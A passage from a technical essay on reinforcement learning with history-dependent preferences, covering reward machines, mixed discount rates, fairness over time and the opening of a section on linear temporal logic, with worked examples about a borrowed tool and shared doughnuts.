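Memory doesn't help with what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. For example, a designer may want an agent always to be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In a known world, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But the list depends on how the world works, so no single reward is right for every world. This is a serious limitation for a learner, which starts without knowing what world it is in.

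### How combining aims creates a need for memory

A preference can also depend on the past when it combines objectives that discount the future at different rates, even if none of those objectives depends on the past. Pitis (2023) proves this in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. The objectives may belong to one person or to several.

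The proof assumes that each aim, and their combination, meets the four classical conditions and so has a utility. It also assumes dynamic consistency, which means that our preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match the preferences we will have tomorrow. Each aim i therefore has its own Bellman equation with a discount γᵢ, and the combination has one with a discount Γ.

The next premise is Pareto indifference, which means that if two plans are equally good according to every aim, they are equally good according to the combination. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, with the same weights everywhere. Finally, Pitis requires the method to work for any set of aims, including aims with different discounts, and to give every aim a nonzero weight.

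Now take two plans that begin with the same action. Let Dᵢ be the difference between their values to aim i from the next step onwards. With two aims, we can work out today's combined difference by discounting each aim and then adding, or by adding first and then discounting. The results must agree:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = Γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

We can choose plans that are equally good under aim 1 but not under aim 2. Then D₁ = 0, and the equation gives γ₂ = Γ. The same argument with the aims swapped gives γ₁ = Γ. The two aims must therefore have the same discount, but we assumed that they could differ.

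Pitis illustrates the problem with someone who can either work or play at each step, which we can think of as a day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount of 0.9. Adding the two aims with equal weights gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

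The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the weights are the same tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play that day and start work the next. The person never starts work, which is the worst plan in the table.

To keep to the original plan, the person has to change the weights. On the first day, rewards k days away are discounted by 0.9ᵏ for work and 0.5ᵏ for play. Multiplying each aim's weight by its own discount after every step preserves these proportions. The weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day, or about 19 (1.8⁵) over five days. On the second day, always working scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person starts work.

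The person has the same options on both days but ranks them differently, so the combined preference depends on history. With constant discounts, the preference depends only on how many days have passed. If the discounts vary with the state and action, as Pitis allows, the preference also depends on what the person did.

Pitis fixes this by adding one number per aim to the state. Each number starts at 1, and every step multiplies it by γᵢ/Γ. An aim's current weight is its original weight times this number. If we set Γ to 0.9, the number for work stays at 1, while the number for play falls to 5/9 of its previous value each day. A day's work then always earns 0.3, but play earns 0.5 on the first day, about 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. This reward is Markovian in the enlarged state, and the best policy is to play once and then work.

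Two numbers are much easier to store than a whole history. But the number for play takes a new value every day, so the enlarged process has infinitely many states. A learning guarantee whose bound grows with the number of states therefore doesn't directly apply. Pitis also leaves the choice of Γ open. This choice doesn't change which plan is best after a given history, but it affects comparisons between different histories, and Pitis regards it as a question about values that can't be settled mathematically.

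Avoiding the extra memory requires giving up a premise. The conflict would disappear if one discount were correct for all aims, but Pitis leaves open whether such a discount exists. Dropping Pareto indifference would allow the combined preference to rank one plan above another even when every aim ranks them equally. Dropping dynamic consistency would allow endless procrastination.

Dynamic consistency lets the first day's preferences govern all later days. Pitis argues that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever, and proposes letting the weights drift back towards those that current preferences would give. In one example, the person gradually comes to value occasional play. Under strict consistency, the person plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With a slow drift, the person plays once, works for 50 days and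 then plays every tenth day. This is worth only slightly less by the same standards, at 3.198, but it still requires memory.

### What a richer state can repair

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a Markovian reward is enough if the state contains enough information about the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) shows how to construct such a state by labelling each original state with enough history to determine the immediate reward. Pitis's 2019 paper gives a more general construction, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same original state and lead to the same ranking of all policies from there on. The new state keeps only the part of the past that still affects the preference, so Markov preference holds automatically.

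This solves the problem of the borrowed tool, but not every problem above. Even a reward that depends on the entire history values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so it can't express a preference for the toss over either outcome. The rule about Ann's and Ben's *expected* totals breaks independence, and adding memory doesn't restore it. If the rule applied instead to what Ann and Ben actually receive by the end of each run, a reward that depended on both totals could express it. Bowling and colleagues find that goals of the form "maximise this total while keeping that one above a limit" can also break both independence and continuity when the limit applies to an expected total.

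Where memory is the only obstacle, the reply is correct, but it weakens the hypothesis. Under the weaker version, a suitable reward exists for some description of the world, but not necessarily for the learner's existing states, and someone still has to find that description. Pitis concedes that the general construction may produce uncountably many states even when the original world has finitely many.

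## Reward machines: a finite memory for rewards

A history-dependent preference is much easier to learn from if it depends on only a small amount of information about the past. Five memory states are enough for the borrowed tool. A reward machine represents this kind of small memory in a form a learner can use.

### The smallest memory that suffices

To find the smallest memory that suffices, we can group histories as in Pitis's general construction, which merges those whose differences no longer affect the preference. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out a general form of this idea for decision problems with a fixed last step. Two histories belong to the same group if they meet three conditions:

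- They end in the same state of the world.
- Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other.
- If the same step follows both, the longer histories also belong to the same group.

Because of the condition on the following step, we can compute the new group from the old group and the latest step, without rereading the history. Haskell proves that this is the coarsest grouping that lets us evaluate the preferences step by step, so any other memory that lets us do so must also separate every pair of histories that this grouping separates.

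Haskell's grouping can need extra memory because it treats two histories as the same only if every plan is equally good after both, not just ranked in the same order. An owner might think every plan slightly worse after a broken promise but still rank the plans as before. The grouping separates the history with the broken promise from the one without it, although the agent should act the same way after both.

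To get a Bellman equation for the best policy, Haskell also assumes that the available choices depend only on the group. If a tool library refuses to lend to anyone who has ever been late, for example, the agent has to remember whether it has ever returned a tool late, even if late returns don't affect its reward.

The coarsest grouping may still have infinitely many groups. If it has finitely many, a finite automaton can track them. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, reads one input at a time, and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. The Myhill–Nerode theorem is a classical result of the same form in automata theory. It shows that a finite automaton can recognise a set of sequences exactly when this kind of grouping is finite.

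### A machine for the borrowed tool

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines. They argue that somebody has to program an artificial agent's rewards anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner. In its simple form, a reward machine has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state, and two rules:

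next memory state = δ(m, ℓ)  reward = ρ(m, ℓ)

Here m is the current memory state and ℓ is the set of labels true of the latest step. A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), determines these labels from the state, action and next state.

For the borrowed tool, we need the labels "borrowed" and "returned". Suppose that breaking the promise costs 10 points:

| Memory state | Label | Next memory state | Reward |
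|---|---|---|---|
| free | borrowed | three left | 0 |
| free | not borrowed | free | 0 |
| three left | returned | free | 0 |
| three left | not returned | two left | 0 |
| two left | returned | free | 0 |
| two left | not returned | one left | 0 |
| one left | returned | free | 0 |
| one left | not returned | broken | −10 |
| broken | any | broken | 0 |

The machine reproduces the reversal in the owner's preferences if we add a label "shelf finished" that gives 4 points in every memory state. Ignoring discounting, an agent with three steps left gets 4 points for finishing the shelf and then returning the tool, and nothing for returning it at once. With one step left, finishing the shelf first gives 4 − 10 = −6, so returning the tool at once is better.

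If the machine also gave a bonus for each kept promise, the agent could borrow and return the tool all day and collect the bonus every second step. Under the table's rewards, an agent that has already broken its promise gets no further penalty for delay, so it has no reason to return the tool. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a more general machine that could fix this, in which each memory state has its own reward function r(s, a, s′). If the state of the world records who has the tool, the function for "broken" can subtract a point for every step that the agent keeps it.

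Some changes need no extra memory. For example, if the owner can release the agent from its promise, we add a label "released" that leads from each of the three countdown states to "free". But no label leads out of "broken", so that state is permanent, which affects learning.

### Learning on the product process

A learner that tracks the memory state as well as the state of the world is back in a Markovian problem, the product process. Its states are pairs (s, m), and its transition probabilities are

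P((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = δ(m, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

All the chance comes from the world, since the memory state follows a fixed rule.

If we ignore the shelf and treat the world as a row of ten locations with the owner's door at one end, the ten locations and five memory states give 50 product states. Only 26 of these can occur if the agent moves at most one location per step. For example, an agent with three steps left has just borrowed the tool, so it must still be at the door.

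Suppose the agent has two steps left, stands one location from the door, and tries to walk back. If the move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place, the next product state is (door, one left) with probability 0.8 and (next to door, one left) with probability 0.2. The agent can still return the tool on time from the door, but from the other location it will break its promise whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted penalty for the attempt is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8.

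The agent doesn't need to know these probabilities in advance. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q of the value of taking each action in each state and acting optimally from then on. On the product process, it makes this update after every step:

Q(s, m, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, m, a) + α · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, m′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The usual convergence theorem applies because the product process is an ordinary Markov decision process. The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, where a state is a pair of location and memory state.

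A learner that knows the machine's rules can learn much more from each step. Suppose the agent's move towards the door fails while it has two steps left. The learner can calculate what the same failure would have meant in every other memory state. With three steps left, the agent would now have two. With one step left, it would have broken its promise and lost 10 points. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these calculated steps counterfactual experiences and feed them all to the learner alongside the real one, so one real step updates the estimates for all five memory states.

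This is valid because the agent's chance of reaching the door does not depend on what it has promised. Each calculated step has the right probability, so the convergence proof for Q-learning still applies. The agent still has to try every action in every location, but no longer in every memory state, so in principle it can learn how to avoid breaking a promise without ever breaking one.

How much counterfactual experiences help depends on the task. In one experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated running robot earned a reward for each lap between two points. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per episode with counterfactual experiences, compared with about six for the next best method, which learned a separate skill for each change of memory state. But when the robot had to pass a series of points and was rewarded only at the last one, the counterfactual experiences,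 like the real ones, rarely contained a reward, so they helped only a little and unreliably. They also take more computation, because the learner makes one update per memory state.

Keeping the world and the memory separate also improves PAC guarantees. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) adapts R-MAX, which explores by treating anything it hasn't tried often enough as highly rewarding. Applied directly to the product process, R-MAX has to learn about every combination of world state, memory state and action. The adapted version, QR-MAX, learns only once how the world responds to each action and reuses this for every memory state. It learns the memory's rule separately, and if that rule is deterministic, one observation of each case is enough.

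With ten world states, four actions and five memory states, R-MAX must learn about 200 combinations. At 39 visits each, as in Trapasso and colleagues' experiments, it needs 7,800 visits. QR-MAX needs 39 visits for each of 40 pairs of world state and action, plus one for each of 50 pairs of memory state and next world state, or 1,610 in total. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which QR-MAX is not near-optimal has a polynomial bound that depends on the smaller total. On a simulated office floor of 12 by 9 squares, R-MAX took about 272,000 steps on average to find an optimal policy and QR-MAX took about 24,000. A version that knew the machine's rules and used counterfactual updates took about 3,100.

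### When the past also changes the world

All of this assumes that only the reward depends on the past, that the learner can see the memory state, and that the memory follows a fixed rule. A probabilistic reward machine relaxes the last assumption. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, give the example of a key that may need several turns to open a door. Similarly, an owner might sometimes let a late return pass, so that the machine moves from "one left" to "broken" with probability 0.9 and to "free" with probability 0.1. In the product process, we multiply P(s′ | s, a) by the probability of the new memory state. Bourel and colleagues prove regret bounds for such machines, assuming that the learner can see the memory state and that the product process is suitably connected.

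The past can also change how the world behaves, as when the drill wears out after a hundred uses or an owner stops lending tools after being let down. Bourel and colleagues note that no PAC guarantee is possible if the dynamics and rewards can depend arbitrarily on the history. Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo therefore proposed regular decision processes, in which the dynamics and rewards depend on the history only through the state of a finite automaton. The learner doesn't see this state or know the automaton.

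*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gave the first algorithm with a polynomial PAC guarantee for these processes. The algorithm acts at random for many episodes and builds an automaton from the results, merging histories that seem to lead to the same distribution of futures. This is a statistical version of the grouping we began with. The algorithm then computes a good policy for the automaton and repeats the procedure with more data.

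The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the usual quantities, such as the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ), and in four that describe the automaton:

- the number of automaton states
- 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest probability that random actions reach a given automaton state in as many steps as there are states (ignoring states that can't be reached)
- 1/μ, where μ measures how different the futures of the two most similar automaton states look under random actions
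- 1/η, where η is the probability of the least likely observation that can follow an action

"Polynomial" can be misleading here, because ρ and μ may be tiny. A new drill and one that has been used once behave identically until one of them wears out, at least a hundred uses later. If the learner chooses at random between two actions, any particular sequence of that length has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. μ is no larger than that, so the guarantee is useless, even though a designer could solve the problem with a counter.

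Ronca and De Giacomo show that any algorithm's bound must depend on all of these quantities, assuming that learning "noisy parity" functions, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. Their own bound is also very large, with one term that grows as 1/(1 − γ)³⁰, which is 10³⁰ when γ = 0.9. If the learner knows a limit on the number of automaton states, the exponent falls to 6 and this factor to a million. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the policies that the algorithm recommends, not the harm done during random exploration, and it requires that the learner can start new episodes.

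Learning from existing records avoids that exploration, but the records may lack the information needed to choose between models. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) describes a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. However many records the planner has, they can't show whether lateness would have persisted into that period. If two models give the same probabilities to everything that could appear in the records, more records will never change the odds between them.

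Cipollone and colleagues' earlier guarantee for learning regular decision processes from records assumes that this doesn't happen. Murjani and Patel found that the assumption failed in three of their four test environments. They also give a fast method that checks whether records could ever distinguish two given models and, if not, finds an experiment that would. Adding such an experiment restored the assumption in all three cases. Similarly, if every promise on record was kept, we can't learn from the records whether the owner forgives a broken one.

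### Counting, labels and combined promises

A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose an owner tolerates late returns as long as the agent has returned more tools on time than late. An agent ahead by three can be late twice more, while one ahead by four can be late three times. Each lead therefore needs its own group, and there is no largest lead. If the owner gives no credit for a lead beyond ten, a finite machine is enough. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward machines to automata with a stack, a memory with no fixed limit. But the product process may then have infinitely many states, as in Pitis's example of work and play.

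A finite approximation is often good enough. In Pitis's example, the shrinking reward for play is below 0.001 from the twelfth day on. A machine could therefore have one state for each of the first eleven days and a twelfth state, in which play earns nothing, for all later days. Its daily reward would never differ from the true one by more than 0.001.

The machine also depends on accurate labels. Suppose a sensor misses one return in a hundred, and the agent returns the tool just in time on 100 occasions. The chance that the machine wrongly ends up in "broken" is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, because one missed return puts it there and no transition leads out of that state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses noisy labels in the related problem of inferring a machine that nobody has written down. Even with a perfect sensor, the designer has to decide whether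 leaving the tool on the owner's doorstep, or bringing it back damaged, counts as "returned".

If the learner can't see the full state of the world, a memory that is sufficient for the reward may not be sufficient for acting. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, use a condition from earlier work on reward machines. The memory state m is sufficient if, together with the present observation o and the action a, it predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

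Pr(o′, r | history, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, m, a)

The machine for the borrowed tool fails this condition if the agent has put the tool in one of two closed boxes. The countdown determines when the promise will be broken, but the agent also has to remember which box to open.

Finally, the number of memory states multiplies when we combine machines. Gaon and Brafman's learners, for example, use a separate automaton for each type of reward, and their state space is the product of the world with all of these automata. Five independent promises of the kind above have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint memory states, which makes 31,250 product states in a world with ten locations. Even if a learner is given the machines' rules and so needs little extra experience, it still has to compute a policy for all the product states, and a full set of counterfactual updates takes 3,125 calculations per step.

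Grouping histories again can reduce this number. If the five tools are interchangeable and have the same owner, only the number of promises with two steps left matters, not which ones they are. The 3,125 joint memory states then fall to 126. Histories can't be grouped this way if the promises are to different people or concern tools that are needed in different places.

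## Fairness over time and the memory it needs

To keep a promise, an agent only has to remember how much time is left and whether it has already broken it. Fairness between people who take turns can require far more memory, because it depends on how much each person has received, and those amounts can grow without limit.

In an example from Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can give one more unit to either of two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Suppose we score the result by doubling the smaller total and adding the larger one, so that the person who is behind counts for more:

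| Totals so far (Ann, Ben) | Give the unit to Ann | Give the unit to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 2 × 2 + 11 = 15 | 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 (better) |
| 2, 10 | 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 (better) | 2 × 2 + 11 = 15 |

The present state is the same in both rows, so an agent that sees only the present can't get both right. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much welfare such an agent can lose. One of n people, chosen at random, receives a unit, and the agent then gives a unit to everyone except one person of its choice. The objective is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the totals, which is zero if anyone has nothing. An agent that remembers the first step leaves out the person who already has a unit, so everyone ends up with one and the Nash welfare is 1. An agent without memory picks the right person with probability 1/n,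 so with ten people its expected Nash welfare is 0.1.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of memory is enough for some measures of fairness. Their example is the gap between the numbers of doughnuts that two people have received, which can grow without limit, like the borrower's lead of punctual returns over late ones. They also prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the record that fairness depends on takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. Running totals generally don't meet these conditions, but strict turn-taking does, because the automaton only has to track whose turn it is and whether anyone has jumped the queue.

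Acting fairly can take less memory than judging fairness. An agent that always gives a doughnut to the person at the front of a queue, then sends them to the back, only has to remember the order, and five people have 120 possible orders. But the order doesn't show how far behind anyone is, so an agent that takes over when Ann has had ten doughnuts and Ben two can't use it to even out their shares.

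### Four notions of a fair schedule

Whether a schedule is fair also depends on when we check it. Let F(t) be the fairness of the history up to step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly fair. Alamdari and colleagues define four notions:

- Long-term fairness: F(t) approaches 1 as t grows.
- Anytime fairness: F(t) ≥ 1 − ε at every step in a given interval, where ε is the tolerated shortfall.
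- Periodic fairness with period k: any k steps in a row include at least one with F(t) = 1. An exact version requires F(t) = 1 at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on.
- Bounded fairness: the same idea as periodic fairness, but an event sets the checkpoints, such as the end of each box of 24 doughnuts.

They leave the choice of F open. For Ann and Ben, we can use 1 minus the gap between their totals divided by the sum of their totals. Suppose the agent serves Ann twice, then Ben twice, and repeats:

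| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person served | Ann | Ann | Ben | Ben | Ann | Ann | Ben | Ben |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |

This schedule is fair in the long term, because the gap never exceeds 2 while the sum keeps growing. It is periodically fair with a period of four but not with a period of two, since neither step 5 nor step 6 is perfectly fair. With ε = 0.2, it is anytime fair from step 7 onwards but not over the first eight steps. The schedule is fair at the end of every box if the doughnuts come in boxes of four, but not if they come in boxes of six, because Ann gets four of the first six.

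A schedule can be fair in the long term even if one person stays behind forever. If Ann gets the first three doughnuts and the agent then alternates, starting with Ben, the gap switches between 2 and 3 forever. F still approaches 1, but the schedule isn't periodically fair for any period. A measure that used the gap without dividing it by the sum would not count this schedule as fair even in the long term.

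People can also have reason to complain when their totals are regularly equal. Alamdari and colleagues suggest measuring the share of time each person is in first place, counting ties, and using the lowest share as the score. If the agent serves Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben, then Ben is level half the time and never ahead, so the score is ½. Serving Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann puts each of them ahead once and raises the score to ¾.

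### Adding the totals to the state

If the state includes everyone's totals, a Markovian reward can express many of these preferences. Just as Bowling and colleagues turn a utility into a reward, Siddique and colleagues pay the agent for whatever each step adds to welfare:

reward = W(R + r) − W(R)

Here R is the list of totals so far, r is what each person receives at this step, and W is the welfare score. When Ann has 10 and Ben has 2, the score in the first table is 2 × 2 + 10 = 14, so serving Ben adds 2 points and serving Ann adds 1. The memory state of the resulting product process is the list of totals.

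This reward maximises the expected welfare of what people actually receive. That aim can conflict with maximising the welfare of people's *expected* totals, which Siddique and colleagues set out to do and treat as equivalent. Suppose, adapting an example from Fan and colleagues, that one plan tosses a coin and gives a whole unit to either Ann or Ben, while another gives each of them 0.4 for certain. The coin toss gives each an expected 0.5, so the Nash welfare of the expected totals is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the certain plan. But the toss always leaves one of them with nothing, so the Nash welfare of the actual totals is always zero. Fan and colleagues choose the expected welfare of actual totals because otherwise a policy could count as fair despite being unfair in every run.

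Adding the totals to the state makes the Bellman equation valid again, but the problem can still be hard to solve. Fan and colleagues consider an agent that hands out a list of items one at a time to people who value them differently. Nothing is random and the agent knows everything, yet getting within a certain constant factor of the best Nash welfare is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations of totals, which is about 97 million when five people share up to 100 doughnuts.

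In practice, learners can still benefit from the totals. Fan and colleagues trained an agent in two small simulated worlds, one with a taxi serving several routes and one with three resources to gather. Using the same learned estimates, the agent achieved higher Nash welfare when it took past totals into account than when it ignored them.

Adding a memory after training may not be enough to make an agent fair. Siddique and colleagues took agents trained only to maximise total reward and adjusted their action probabilities using a separate network that tracked the totals. In a simulated harvest of four crops, the adjustment raised one agent's average reward from its most neglected crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained for fairness from the start with the same learning algorithm earned 52 from its most neglected crop, though its total reward was 483, compared with 804 for the adjusted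 agent. The adjustment probably had so little effect because it multiplies the original probabilities, so an action the agent almost never took remains rare.

### More training data from the same experience

A learner with a separate estimate for every combination of totals would need a huge amount of experience. The FairQCM algorithm from Alamdari and colleagues reduces this by using each real step to work out what would have happened with other totals. Suppose three people have had 7, 8 and 8 doughnuts and the agent serves the first. FairQCM also calculates the new totals and the reward for the same action if they had started with 8, 9 and 9, or 9, 9 and 10, and adds these cases to the training data.

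This is the same idea as counterfactual experiences for reward machines, and it works because past totals don't affect who comes to the counter next. But there are infinitely many possible totals, so FairQCM can use only a few. In the doughnut experiments, it raised each person's count by one or two, which gives 2³ = 8 extra cases per step for three people and 2⁵ = 32 for five.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version with a table of estimates converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The algorithm must choose the alternative totals before it sees the outcome of the action. For example, if it added extra cases only after the agent won a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

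In their main doughnut experiment, five people are each at the counter with probability 0.8 at every step, and the agent hands out one doughnut per step for 100 steps. It wastes the doughnut if it picks someone who is absent. The reward is the sum of log(count + 1) over the five people, or zero if the doughnut is wasted. They compared FairQCM with four other learners:

- one that stored the same totals but used no extra cases
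- one that stored only how far each person was ahead of the lowest total
- one that reset the totals to zero whenever everyone was level
- a recurrent neural network, which has to learn for itself what to remember

Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, FairQCM achieved the highest Nash welfare. The recurrent network beat some of the others and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts. However, FairQCM's neural network trained on batches of 2,048 cases, compared with 64 for the learners that stored totals, which may explain some of its advantage. A simpler experiment, with three people and 12 steps per episode, avoided this problem by using tables instead of neural networks. FairQCM again scored highest and needed the fewest real steps.

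The second task was lending. There are two groups of two applicants, one starting with a repayment probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. Each repayment or default moves the applicant's probability up or down by 0.1, within limits. At each of 40 steps, the bank chooses one person to lend to and loses a point for every extra loan one group has received compared with the other. It also receives a large penalty if its final profit margin is below 10%. FairQCM again produced the fairest lending, and all the learners met the profit target. The target may have been easy to meet while lending fairly. A repayment earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 1, so at the starting probabilities a loan earns an average of 0 in one group and 0.8 in the other. Lending equally to both would earn about 0.4 per loan.

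### Discounting the past

These methods still have to deal with totals that keep growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Remember, but also, Forget*, propose letting old benefits fade. Each person's tally Z is updated by the rule

Zₜ = γₚ · Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is what the person receives at step t and γₚ is a discount factor for the past, between 0 and 1. Setting γₚ to 1 gives perfect recall, and setting it to 0 ignores the past completely.

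If nobody can receive more than 1 per step and γₚ = 0.9, the tally can never exceed 10, because a tally of 10 becomes at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 at the next step. In general, the limit is the largest possible benefit divided by 1 − γₚ. For a person who receives 1 at every step, the tallies are:

| Steps | Perfect recall | γₚ = 0.99 | γₚ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 10.0 |
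| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

The discounted tally can still take infinitely many values, but rounding makes the number of values finite. With intervals of 0.1, a tally with γₚ = 0.9 needs 100 intervals however long the process runs, while perfect recall needs 100,000 after 10,000 steps. Averaging each person's benefits over time would also keep the values small, but the learner would need to store the number of steps so far, which grows without limit.

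A bounded memory can still be very large. With ten people and 100 intervals for each person, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many for a table. Kumar and Yeoh therefore used a neural network in an experiment with ten people and two items to hand out at each step. Two of the people always valued the items highly, so an agent that maximized only immediate benefit would keep giving the items to those two. The reward weighted improvements in fairness at 0.9 and immediate benefit at 0.1. They trained each kind of learner ten times, for a million steps each time, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps.

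Learners that ignored the past produced high inequality at every episode length. Perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than ignoring the past, while learners with discounted tallies still learned fair policies. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough when the goal was Nash welfare, but 0.99 worked better when the goal was to raise the lowest total, probably because that reward changes less often. Discounting helped even though Kumar and Yeoh judged all the learners by their true, undiscounted totals, which are what perfect recall tracks.

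The experiment leaves open whether perfect recall can work over long periods. A million steps is only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and some of the weaker learners were still improving when training ended. Kumar and Yeoh also didn't test a learner that stores only the differences between people's totals. When the goal is to raise the lowest total, those differences are enough to calculate the reward, and they stay small as long as the agent is fair.

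### Should old injustice expire?

Discounting may help a learner, but it is harder to defend as an account of fairness. Suppose Ann receives one unit per step for 100 steps while Ben gets nothing. With γₚ = 0.9, Ann's tally is 10 and Ben's is 0. If the agent then always serves the person with the lower tally, Ben's tally overtakes Ann's after seven steps, when he has received only seven units to her 100.

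If there is nothing to hand out for 50 steps before Ben's turn, Ann's tally falls to about 0.05, and a single unit puts Ben ahead. The people who benefited from an injustice therefore gain by delaying any remedy. Kumar and Yeoh accept that perfect recall is especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is important.

Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting mainly because it keeps learning manageable over long periods and because people give less weight to older events when they judge fairness. They also give an example in which perfect recall overcompensates. Suppose Ann is alone for ten steps and receives one unit at each, and then Ben arrives. With perfect recall, an agent that evens out the totals gives Ben the next ten units, although nobody had treated him unfairly. With γₚ = 0.9, he gets only the next five.

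The problem in this example is that Ben had no claim to Ann's earlier units because he wasn't there, not that those units are old. Discounting halves the unjustified compensation without removing it. It would also halve the compensation if Ben had been present and the agent had refused to serve him. A better memory would count only the steps when both were present. As in Nozick's theory, how people came to have what they have matters, as well as how much they have.

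Kumar and Yeoh base their claim that judgements of fairness fade partly on evidence that people become more willing to forgive a wrong as time passes. This evidence may show how people judge fairness, but memory can also distort judgements, as the cold-water experiment showed. Even when forgiveness is reasonable, it seems to be for the victim to grant, whereas a discount factor automatically reduces the weight of past wrongs.

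The case for discounting past benefits is stronger when their effects fade. Someone who missed a doughnut last year isn't hungrier today because of it, and correcting the old imbalance may do less good than feeding whoever is hungry now. But someone who missed a year of school may be worse off for decades, and the disadvantage may grow. Using the same discount factor for both benefits would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

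Kumar and Yeoh use a standard result from control theory to show that a tally with a fixed linear update rule is certain to stay bounded only if every past contribution eventually fades. Other kinds of finite memory can keep a permanent record. For example, the agent could count what it owes Ben, up to 100 units, and reduce the count only when it pays him. The debt would then never expire, but the agent would ignore anything it owed him above 100.

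## Temporal logic: saying what is wanted over a whole course of events, and whether it can be learned

A reward machine gives points step by step, so its designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a broken promise. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer assigns no points and instead writes a condition that the whole course of events should meet, such as "the agent eventually returns every tool it borrows". The learner then tries to maximize the probability of meeting that condition. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for checking computer systems, and many researchers now use it to set goals for learners. Its formulas are easy to read, but for most of them, including the two most natural ways of writing a promise, no learner can have a PAC guarantee.

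### Writing a promise as a formula

An LTL formula is true or false of an endless sequence of steps, each with its own set of labels. "Linear", as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains, means that the logic considers a single sequence of time points. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), it has four operators:

| Formula | Holds at a step if |
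|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the next step |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at this step or a later one |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at this step and every later one |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that |

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the sequence's first step. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses some standard control problems as formulas. "G up" requires the agent to keep a pole balanced, and "F G up" requires it to swing a pendulum up and hold it there.

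With the labels "borrowed" and "returned", we can write promise-keeping in at least three ways. The *eventual promise* sets no deadline:

G (borrowed → F returned)

The *deadline promise* allows three steps, as in the earlier examples:

G (borrowed → (X returned ∨ XX returned ∨ XXX returned))

The *hundred-step promise* applies the same deadline, but only to tools borrowed in the first hundred steps. If K stands for everything after the G in the deadline promise, the formula is

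K ∧ XK ∧ XXK ∧ … ∧ X⁹⁹K

where X⁹⁹ means "next" 99 times over.
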